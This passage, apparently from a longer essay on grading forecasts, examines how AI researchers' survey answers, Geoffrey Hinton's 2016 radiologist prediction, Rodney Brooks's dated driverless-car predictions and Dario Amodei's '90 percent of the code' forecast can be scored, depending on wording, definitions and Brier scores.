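Grace and her co-authors also varied how they asked the question. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and said in how many years the milestone would become that likely. The others received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave the probability of reaching the milestone by each date. A respondent with settled beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve in both formats.

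AI researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. In 2023, the 50 percent point for automating all tasks was 2040, or 17 years away, among those asked for the year in which a given probability would be reached. It was 2057, or 34 years away, among those asked for the probability by a given year. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight. Asking for probabilities by fixed dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022, and the survey team doesn't know which format is more accurate.

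The median answers, before any curve-fitting, show both effects of wording.

| What respondents estimated | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10 percent | 0 percent |
| Chance within 20 years | 30 percent | 2 percent |
| Chance at the longest date offered | 50 percent (40 years) | 10 percent (50 years) |

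In the tasks column, the typical researcher asked when the chance would reach 50 percent said in 20 years. The typical researcher asked how likely it was within 20 years said 30 percent. Journalists who ask researchers "When will this happen?" should therefore expect a different forecast from those who ask "How likely is it by 2045?", and the difference is not evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

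Unlike the switch from tasks to occupations, other changes of wording made little difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that four versions of a question about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes got median answers of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the 2016 questions. The 296 researchers surveyed gave a 50 percent chance of "human-level machine intelligence" by 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 survey.

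### When a task counts as "feasible"

For the 39 single tasks, the survey used a more detailed definition, under which a task was feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year." Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would choose to do so.

Respondents gave the electrical wiring task a 50 percent chance of being feasible by about 2040. If a large laboratory in 2040 had the knowledge, money and staff to build a wiring robot in eight months, but chose not to because it saw no profit in it, the task would count as feasible under the survey's definition, even if nobody had built a prototype and electricians had as much work as ever. A researcher who had given an 80 percent chance would then get a Brier score of 0.04. A reader who assumed that the forecast was about robots on sale would score it 0.64.

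"Feasible" is thus a weaker condition than a successful demonstration, and it is hard to grade. A working robot would prove that the task was feasible, but the absence of one wouldn't prove that it was infeasible, because a laboratory might have been able to build one and chosen not to. To mark the forecast false, a grader would need to know what the best laboratories could have done with another year. A clairvoyant might know that, but a human judge would have to rely on the laboratories' own engineers, who might disagree.

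The definition sensibly separates technical progress, which AI researchers know about, from business decisions and regulation, where the survey paper acknowledges they may lack expertise. A question about when robots that do wiring will be on the market would have mixed the two.

### How the answers become one date

Grace and her co-authors fitted a gamma distribution, a type of smooth curve, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. They then averaged the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The published date, 2047, is the year in which that average reaches 50 percent, so it need not be a year that any respondent gave.

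A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. Adamczewski gives the example of a researcher who put the chance at 90 percent within 150 years, while the fitted curve puts it at 99.98 percent. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every point exactly, the combined result barely changed.

The choice of average matters more. The mean number of years is misleading because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. For a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations, the mean answer was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging the probabilities for a given year avoids this problem but can hide a split among respondents. For both 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski finds one large cluster of respondents who think full automation of occupations by that year is almost impossible and another who think it is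 almost certain. If five researchers put the chance at 0, 0, 5, 95 and 100 percent, the mean is 40 percent, an answer none of them gave, and the median is 5 percent.

Adamczewski prefers the median, though he has very low confidence that it is an improvement. He also pools the tasks and occupations answers with equal weight, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He does this because readers will remember one date however the results are reported, and if there are two, many will pick the one that suits them.

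If the two groups were thinking of different events, the pooled date of 2073 hides both forecasts and doesn't predict either event, like the blended 55 percent in the earlier lawyer example. Adamczewski replies that the original authors already pool the fixed-year and fixed-probability answers, which also disagree, so keeping only tasks and occupations apart is inconsistent. That is a fair criticism of the published dates, but it could equally be a reason to report all four results separately.

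His advice to show the spread of opinion is easier to accept. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of the researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1 to 60 percent. The shaded band in the published graphs is far narrower because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average, and a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of opinion.

### The dates in the press

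Most headlines about the 2023 survey have given only the date for automating all tasks. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* kept the probability, and the article gave both definitions. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* replaced the 50 percent chance with "could" and the comparison of cost and quality with "human-level intelligence". The headline of Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* offered the year in which AI "will take control", but the article said the survey made no such prediction and explained that 2116 was the date for when it would be technically possible to automate every occupation.

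The instruction about feasibility is also easy to leave out. Portfolio describes the tasks milestone as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but omits "Think feasibility, not adoption".

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people at the end of 2047, but most workplaces still employ people and governments remain in charge, someone who remembers only that "experts predicted 2047" might grade the experts on any of these three outcomes.

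| What the reader thinks experts predicted | Did it happen? | Brier score if the reader heard a certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Machines able to do every task | Yes | 0 |
| Every occupation automatable | Yes | 0 |
| Most jobs gone | No | 1 |
| AI in control | No | 1 |

The tasks group gave only a 50 percent chance. Leaving out that probability turns a highly uncertain forecast into a claim that can be completely right or wrong, and without the definition, readers have to decide for themselves whether it came true.

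Scholars quote the survey selectively too. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Six gave only the tasks date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, also gives the tasks date of 2047, although it warns that different wordings produce substantially different results. Researchers had already moved the tasks date to 2042 in the later survey, but AI Impacts did not publish that survey until five months after the review.

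## Radiologists and driverless taxis: a laboratory result, a product, a job

AI Impacts told the researchers it surveyed to think about feasibility rather than adoption. People who make forecasts in talks or blog posts seldom give such an instruction, so their audience decides what the forecast covers. A new technology might work in a laboratory, then go on sale, then run without a person standing by, then spread widely, and only then change how many people have jobs.

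Two well-known forecasts are now old enough to grade step by step. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions, partly to counter claims that driverless cars were about to arrive.

### "People should stop training radiologists now"

Hinton made his remark at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference, according to Data Skeptic, a podcast about data science. He compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, would do better than radiologists within five years, then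 added that "it might be ten years". Mukherjee (2017), in *AI versus MD*, quotes him repeating the forecast with both deadlines.

Hinton compared machines with radiologists but didn't specify what they would be compared on. "Completely obvious" sounds like near-certainty, but his second deadline allowed twice as much time, and he gave no probability for either deadline.

Many people took Hinton's remark as a forecast about jobs. According to a blurb on Digital Podcast, Hinton argued that most radiologists would be out of a job within five years. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, classifies the remark as a labour-market forecast and marks it wrong because the number of radiologists has grown. In The New Republic, a trainee radiologist describes medical students asking whether the trainees expect to have a job in ten years. A commenter in the forum thread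 *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* interpreted the remark as something closer to a claim about feasibility, that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from legal requirements for a trained physician.

Hinton's statement can reasonably be read as a prediction about jobs. Advice to stop training people makes sense only if there will be too little work for them, and he compared radiologists to a coyote about to fall. Joshua Gans, an economist who was at the conference, separates the prediction from the advice. He takes the prediction to be that AI would do the diagnostic part of radiology without human help, which was within Hinton's expertise. Whether to stop training radiologists also depended on matters outside that expertise, such as what other work they do.

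### Four grades for one remark

The grade for accuracy at reading images depends on how much of the image the AI is expected to read. Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* reports that some AI tools interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better, and puts the average human error rate at 3 to 5 percent. But most tools look for only one thing. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which an AI system found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed a second fracture an inch away, because the company had trained it only on the first bone. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of models to cover even a modest share of what they see in a day.

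Hinton was therefore right about some single findings, but the evidence doesn't support him on the harder task of noticing whatever is wrong on a scan. The evidence is also thin in general. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3 percent of the radiology tools cleared in the United States by early December 2025 had a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study.

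Approved products are much easier to count. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 1,039 radiology tools on its list of AI devices after its December 2025 update. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the full list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, 76 percent of them (roughly 1,230) in radiology. Anyone who took Hinton to be predicting a wave of products would mark him right. But being on the list doesn't establish that a tool beats a radiologist. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised by the end of 2025 went through a streamlined procedure rather than the more rigorous alternatives.

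AI is rarely used clinically without a radiologist checking its readings. The Verge's *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU* reported in 2022 that the company Oxipit had won European clearance for a tool that reads chest X-rays without a radiologist. The clearance came after Hinton's five-year deadline and covered only one kind of image. In June 2026, the FDA gave two newer systems "breakthrough" status, which can speed up a review but isn't approval. These systems process a whole chest X-ray and draft the report, so they may overcome the limit of one finding per model. A radiologist still reviews the draft (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). One system with this status, Aidoc's First Read, was for investigational use only, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

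Employment of radiologists rose instead. US training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before, and vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Gans, who takes these figures from Mousa, adds that average income had reached $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. By then it was also using more than 250 AI models in radiology. In June 2026, Imaging Technology News quoted a Mount Sinai radiologist who still described a staff shortage and a growing volume of scans.

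If "completely obvious" means 95 percent, the grades at the ten-year deadline are as follows, with lower Brier scores better.

| What the listener took Hinton to predict | Position in 2026 | Grade | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists at some single findings | Some tools do | Right | Below 0.01 |
| AI beats radiologists at finding whatever is wrong | Most tools look for one condition | Wrong on present evidence | 0.90 |
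| Regulators authorise many AI products | Roughly 1,230 on the US list | Right | Below 0.01 |
| AI routinely reads scans with no radiologist | Rare, and limited to certain images | Wrong | 0.90 |
| There is less work for radiologists | Record training places and many vacancies | Wrong | 0.90 |

Keith Dreyer, a radiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, told a radiology conference in November 2016 that AI would augment the profession and not make it obsolete, according to RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016). His forecast conflicts with Hinton's on employment, where Dreyer was right and Hinton was wrong. The forecasts don't conflict on accuracy, because a machine could read scans better than any radiologist and still leave radiologists with plenty to do.

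### What Hinton says he meant

In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. His clarification would move the grade to the top rows of the table and remove the last row.

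A year later, Hinton described the forecast differently. In an interview published in June 2026 as Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had predicted that in about five years radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore", and he called it "a bad prediction". This version turned his 2016 claim about capability into one about adoption, which is harder to satisfy because AI can do better than radiologists while hospitals still employ people to read scans.

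He gave two reasons. The first was that he had misjudged what radiologists do, because he was thinking of a former student who disliked people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Gans says diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time, and the rest goes to work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

Hinton also did not account for demand. When reading a scan becomes cheaper, hospitals order more scans. Suppose AI took over all the diagnosis, and the rest of a radiologist's work grew in line with the number of scans. Hospitals would then need a third fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but as many as before if the number of scans rose by half.

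Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans "in the end", but when asked whether there would be fewer radiologists than today, he said he didn't know for sure. His new forecast has no deadline, so nobody can mark it wrong. Tetlock and his colleagues describe this excuse, in which a forecaster says the event will happen eventually.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their jobs looked unusually exposed to AI, so he thinks their survival should make people more confident about other jobs. Hinton answers in the 2026 interview that radiology is unusual because demand for scans can grow so much. He expects AI to replace call-centre workers, since cheaper answers won't make people phone much more often. One profession can't settle that argument, and the grade on a forecast about radiologists' employment is poor evidence about jobs where demand is fixed.

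### Brooks's dates and his notation

Unlike Hinton, Brooks wrote his forecasts down so that people could hold him to them. He is an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has founded several robot companies. In his original post, he promised to review the list every January until 2050, when he will be 95. He used three abbreviations, sometimes combining them.

| Notation | Meaning | What would make it wrong |
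|---|---|---|
| NET 2028 | "No earlier than" 2028 | It happens before 2028 |
| BY 2031 | It will happen by 2031 | It hasn't happened by the end of 2031 |
| NET 2027, BY 2031 | It will happen in that window | It happens before 2027 or after 2031 |
| NIML | "Not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050 | It happens before 2050 |

For some technologies, Brooks gave a separate date for each step. He predicted that a robot able to navigate almost any US home, with its stairs and clutter, would be demonstrated in a laboratory no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold at an affordable price no earlier than 2035. His earliest date for an affordable robot was thus nine years after his earliest date for a demonstration, so a reader who saw a demonstration in 2026 would be wrong to conclude that he had predicted home robots for most people that year. He wrote that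 his milestones for driverless cars were "not about demonstrations, but about viable sustainable businesses".

Brooks admitted that complete precision was almost impossible, and some of his entries are imprecise. One prediction concerns when investors will realise that a start-up needs more than deep learning, and he remarked that there would be no way to know exactly when that happened. Another gives 2025 for the deployment of a certain kind of conversational agent, without "no earlier than" or "by" before the year.

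Brooks also expected people to insist that things on his list had already happened, so he specified what would count as a flying car. It had to be able to go anywhere an ordinary car can, and someone without a pilot's licence had to be able to take it on a 100-mile trip, much of it in the air. Companies later used the name for electric helicopters with no wheels, which clearly didn't meet his definition. He didn't write a comparable definition of "driverless".

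### The 2026 review

In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Six said something would happen "no earlier than" a given date, and settling them early was still a forecast, but a very safe one, because each event still looked well out of reach. For example, electric cars had made up less than 8.5 percent of US car sales in 2025, so he judged that they would not reach 30 percent before 2027. He also judged that no robot would be doing several elder care tasks in people's homes before 2028, since none could reliably help an elderly person wash or get out of bed.

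The seventh prediction was wrong. Brooks had predicted regular tourist flights to the edge of space, more than one a week, by 2026. One of the two companies in the business had paused its flights for two years, and the other was still building new vehicles. He opens his discussion by saying that events had guaranteed his spaceflight predictions were correct, but concedes a few paragraphs later that he had been too optimistic. By his own notation, six of the seven predictions were right and one was wrong.

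The most interesting early call was on Brooks's prediction that driverless taxi services would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in the US market, operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Brooks doesn't think Waymo's cars are driverless in the sense that companies once promised, because three groups of people help them. Customer agents talk to passengers who report problems. Other remote staff can give a car instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go to cars that need help, for instance because a passenger has left a door open. Brooks still decided to count Waymo's service for the 50-city prediction. He excluded only cars with a human safety driver in a front seat, which ruled out Tesla's.

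Using the looser rule was a good way to handle a disputed definition. Under that rule the event could more easily count as having happened, and Brooks's prediction still held, so it can be graded without settling what "driverless" means. But another prediction on the same list does depend on that definition.

### Has the 2032 prediction already failed?

In 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" before 2032, even in a restricted area. He added that Uber, Lyft and conventional taxis could already do this. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reprints his January 2025 note, in which he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He has left the prediction open because people are in the loop and the cars are less flexible than human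 drivers about where they stop.

The argument that Brooks has already lost starts with how people ordinarily use the word "driverless". In December 2017, days before Brooks published his list, the forum post *The winding road to fully automated cars passes more milestones* (2017) said driverless cars had become a reality, because Waymo was running cars in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Brooks's own 2018 post mentioned those cars as the first unoccupied ones on public roads and did not rule out remote help. Crooked Timber's *Driving across the uncanny valley* (2020) also treated removing the safety driver as the important change. Waymo's remote staff advise the car rather than steer it, and Brooks agrees that this is different from a driver taking the wheel. He also can't easily count Waymo as driverless for the 50-city prediction but not for this one.

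Brooks's best defence is that he defined "truly driverless" before there was much to argue about. In January 2019, he wrote that it meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", and *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) repeats that note. He says everyone in 2018 understood self-driving cars to mean what engineers call level 4, at which a car needs no human to take over within its approved area and weather conditions.

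A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much human help can matter to driverless taxis. Waymo said its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. More than 7,000 dark signals produced a backlog of requests, and stationary cars added to the traffic jams. The incident also partly supports the other side, because most of the cars' difficulty came from waiting for confirmation, and Waymo responded by letting them make more decisions without it.

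Brooks has a clearer case on the wording about stops. Waymo chooses where to pick him up, and it rarely drops him at his own house on a steep hill. On a ride in August 2026, it left him somewhere else even though he had spent over 20 minutes on the line with customer support. A taxi driver would usually have taken him to his house. But Waymo's stopping points are nothing like the marked stops, similar to bus stops, that Brooks had imagined for the earliest driverless taxis, so the service falls somewhere between two of his predictions.

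All his driverless-car milestones also require a viable business. He puts Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million, but that doesn't show the service is profitable.

Brooks gave no probability, but suppose he thought there was a 10 percent chance of such a service before 2032. His Brier score would be 0.81 if Waymo counts, and 0.01 if it doesn't and no other service qualifies in time.

Remote help seems a weak reason to keep the prediction open, because the 2018 text doesn't mention it and Brooks has already waived it once. The stopping points and the finances are better reasons. An outside grader would want to compare the share of Waymo passengers who get out at the address they asked for with the share of Uber passengers who do so on the same streets. Brooks's evidence is his own experience, including about two dozen rides in 2025. If Waymo did nearly as well as Uber on that measure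 and was making a profit, the prediction would have failed.

A figure could also have settled the dispute over remote help. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks called the rate of human intervention the key metric for self-driving cars. He says people believe remote staff step in every few miles, but the companies don't publish the rate. If a prediction set a maximum rate, a grader would at least know what information to ask for.

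### Why "no earlier than" is easy to satisfy

Delay can never make a "no earlier than" prediction wrong. Someone who predicts that a technology will arrive no earlier than 2100 will almost certainly be right during their lifetime, and would also be right if it never arrived. Brooks counts his electric-car prediction as correct even though he calls the date "probably wildly optimistic". He says much the same about his predictions for people on Mars, which he expects to mark as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036.

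Even Brooks sometimes reads the notation as an estimate of when something will happen. He writes that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger", because nobody has shown one working in a laboratory. Under his own rules, the lack of progress makes those predictions safer, because they could fail only if the robots arrived before those dates.

Brooks has partly allowed for this. He marks correct predictions green and those that were too pessimistic red. In one earlier scorecard, 14 were green and one was red. He also reserved light blue for "no earlier than" predictions that had gone green but still hadn't come true years later. Readers learn more from this than from green alone, though it depends on Brooks going back to change the colour.

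The dates did carry information in 2018, because other people were predicting the opposite. Brooks kept a list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and in his judgement none of those had come true. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Brooks's "not before 2022" contradicted forecasts like these, and events could have proved him wrong. His "not before 2036" for a permanent colony on Mars was a much safer prediction.

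### Research, hype, deployment and economic change

Brooks thinks people make bad forecasts because they see one part of a technology's development moving fast and assume the rest will keep up. His *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) estimates how long each part takes.

| Stage | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Models of neurons date from 1943, and deep learning took over image labelling in 2012 |
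| Hype | No fixed length, but often very fast | Advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale | Household electricity, commercial aviation, shipping containers |

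Brooks says that once a method works in the laboratory, a "gold rush" often follows, with major improvements every six months or so. Someone who sees only that phase will expect jobs to change at the same speed. Self-driving cars show how wrong that expectation can be. Brooks saw a talk about one driving on a German motorway in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In 2026, Waymo had permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars.

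A reader of the post objected that the cycles are getting shorter, and that generative AI might become commonplace in 10 years, where earlier inventions took 20 to 50. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which people had also made about all his earlier examples. His reply gives a reason to be suspicious of the reader's claim, but no evidence about how fast AI is spreading.

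Brooks himself provides some of the evidence for the objection. He points out that copying software costs nothing and needs no new supply chain if the computers already exist. He dates the general acceptance of large language models as the next big thing in AI to 2023, only six years after the research paper that made them possible. In his January 2026 scorecard, he described rapid improvement in AI coding assistants over about a year. Even the robotaxi business, which depends on hardware, has been growing quickly. He cites an estimate that Waymo had 800 cars in San Francisco in August 2025. A year later the company had permission for five times that number, though not all of them were necessarily on the road.

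Some software has also spread slowly. Engineers defined IPv6, a new system of internet addresses, in 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. There was no technical obstacle to adopting it, but by the end of 2017 it carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks says his own methods would have led him to expect universal use by about 2010. Radiology is a more recent case. Software that reads scans costs little to copy, but Gans describes two obstacles to its use. Developers who retrain a model need fresh approval from the regulator, and insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one error could affect many patients at once.

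The two sides also count from different starting points. Language models took six years to win general acceptance if the count starts with the 2017 paper, or 80 if it starts with the first mathematical model of a neuron. Brooks uses the longer history to argue that research is slow, but the shorter one would be more useful for forecasting the spread of today's chatbots. Generative AI is too new to show whether 50 years is still the right estimate for the last step, a reshaped economy.

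## Two company forecasts: 90 percent of the code and an automated research intern

Hinton and Brooks forecast what other people would build and use. When an AI company forecasts its own staff's work, it may hold the only figures that could settle the forecast. Two such forecasts are now past their dates. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that AI would soon be writing 90 percent of "the code". That October, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026.

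### What Amodei said

The Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025) is the transcript of a public interview from March 10, 2025. Asked whether AI would let people do much more than they can now or leave everyone idle on a basic income, Amodei said he had "a fair amount of concern" about jobs. He used programming as his example because AI was making the most progress there. He said "we are not far from the world" in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

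He then said programmers would still decide what the software was for, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as it was bad at these tasks. He thought AI would eventually take over these tasks too, in every industry, but gave no date.

"The code" could mean the world's code or only Anthropic's. Amodei introduced the remark with "what we are finding", which suggests he was describing his own company's experience, but he also said "the world", which suggests everyone's. He didn't say how to measure AI's share, either. A grader could count every line that anyone types or generates, or only the lines that programmers merge into the shared code other people use. A grader could also try to measure how much of the work's value came from AI.

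The deadlines are clearer. The three-to-six-month window ran from June 10 to September 10, 2025, and the twelve months ended on March 10, 2026. But Amodei gave no probability for either forecast, and "I think" sounds firmer than "may". A few minutes earlier, he had given a number for a much bigger forecast, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within about two to four years.

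### How a forecast about code became a story about jobs

Three days after the interview, Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, wrote in Fortune that Amodei's prediction "could kill thousands of jobs in software development". The headline ended "for software developer jobs". The article quoted "may" correctly and mentioned that programmers would still set the goals, but the caption under Amodei's photograph said that AI would be writing all code by the same time next year. Business Insider wrote that AI "could" be doing so, which kept the doubt, but added "and not software developers".

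Journalists had some reason to write about jobs, since the question had been about jobs and Amodei expected AI to eventually do everything people can do. But he put dates only on the part about code. Readers who combined those dates with his worry about employment came away with a forecast he hadn't made, that most programmers would be out of work within a year. In September 2025 he complained that people thought he had been proved wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers".

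Fore also reported a rival forecast from Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, who said that AI could write 20 to 30 percent of the code, not 90. The two forecasts may not contradict each other, because Krishna didn't specify whose code he meant either, and the article gives no deadline for his figure. Google was already reporting that AI produced more than 25 percent of its new code, so by that measure his forecast was true when he made it.

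### The verdicts of autumn 2025

The Information, a technology news site, published one of the first verdicts in a column headed *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*. Its reporters asked Claude to grade the forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI was generating about 40 percent of all code, but only 20 to 25 percent of the code in finished products. The column appeared in the same week as a September 2 court ruling on Google, so the forecast's six months still had a few days left, although the column said more than six months had passed.

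A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the estimates were so far below 90 percent that a large error wouldn't change the grade. The founder of a software start-up told the same reporters that AI might well be writing or drafting 90 percent of the code for the parts of an app that users see, but much less of the code behind them.

In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90 percent of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Several news articles reported only the first statement.

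In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed the claim. He took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone, which he considered the charitable reading. He estimated that AI was writing around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams and about 50 percent across the company. He thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50 if one counted all code that was at all useful, including single-use scripts, but that most people wouldn't count it that way.

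His figures rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check them. But in September Amodei himself said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code, which also fell short of a plain claim to have reached 90%.

To judge how wrong the forecast was, Greenblatt estimated that Amodei would have given around a 65 percent chance of reaching 90 percent within six months, if he thought the most likely moment was halfway between three and six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42 if the event didn't happen and 0.12 if it did. Greenblatt had expected it not to happen, and he guessed that he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one "bit", which means he would have given the actual outcome about twice the probability Amodei did. On the six-month deadline alone, Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35 percent, so a forecaster would have needed to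 give a miss a 70 percent chance to beat him by one bit.

### From half to more than four-fifths

By January 2026, some engineers had stopped writing code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Cherny said AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the company's. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan the figure was 70 to 90 percent company-wide and about 90 percent for Claude Code itself. Cherny and the spokesperson gave different answers to what sounded like the same question. Cherny may have been generalising from the engineers around him, who build Claude Code and have good reason to use it.

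The same thing happened at OpenAI. A researcher who posts as "roon" said AI wrote 100 percent of his code, but a few months later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI used its coding agent Codex for "the majority of actual coding".

Figures from elsewhere were much lower. Microsoft had reported about 30 percent in April 2025, and Salesforce had reported a similar share. Nolan also cites a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29 percent of the Python functions Americans posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Academic studies take time to publish, so they may describe an earlier period than their dates suggest. Google's share has since risen to 50 and then 75 percent, still below what Amodei had forecast for 2025.

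Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, two months after the twelve-month deadline. This is the most useful figure so far because Anthropic specified the unit and the month. The true share could have been 90 percent, but Anthropic would probably have said so. Greenblatt had expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, and at 14 months it was close but perhaps not yet true.

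John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, set a calendar reminder to check the forecast after a year, expecting to laugh at it. Instead, he wrote in *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of all lines of code being written that day. He had no count to support this. The grid below compares these estimates with the readings.

| What "the code" means | Autumn 2025 | First half of 2026 | Grade for "90 percent within six months" |
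|---|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | About 40 percent, by Claude's estimate | Perhaps over 90 percent, by Gruber's guess | Wrong, and possibly late |
| Code in finished products, worldwide | 20 to 25 percent, by Claude's estimate | Well below 90 percent at most companies that gave figures | Wrong |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50 percent, by Greenblatt's estimate | Over 80 percent in May | Wrong, but only months late |
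| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90 percent than to 50 | Presumably higher | Possibly right |
| Code from the teams that use AI most | About 90 percent | 90 to 100 percent | Right |
| Programmers' jobs | Anthropic had not dismissed 90 percent of its engineers | Still hiring | Wrong |

The twelve-month forecast is harder to grade because it has a weaker verb and a vaguer quantity. If "essentially all" means at least 95 percent of merged code, Anthropic probably hadn't reached it by March 10, 2026, although Cherny had. But Amodei only said this "may" happen. If it didn't, reading "may" as 10 percent gives him a Brier score of 0.01, while reading it as 90 percent gives him 0.81. Greenblatt, who is otherwise critical, points out that people often misquote this part as a firm expectation.

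In January 2026, Amodei made a harder forecast, saying the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish, including the design decisions he had left to people in 2025. In a later interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was talking about the general trend, but a margin of a year or two would cover almost any miss on a forecast of three to six months.

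### Why 90 percent of the code is not 90 percent of the work

Suppose programmers keep writing as much code as before, and AI adds ten times that amount. AI's share is then 10/11, or 91 percent, although it hasn't replaced any code that a person would have written. Gruber thinks something like this has happened, because people use AI to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written.

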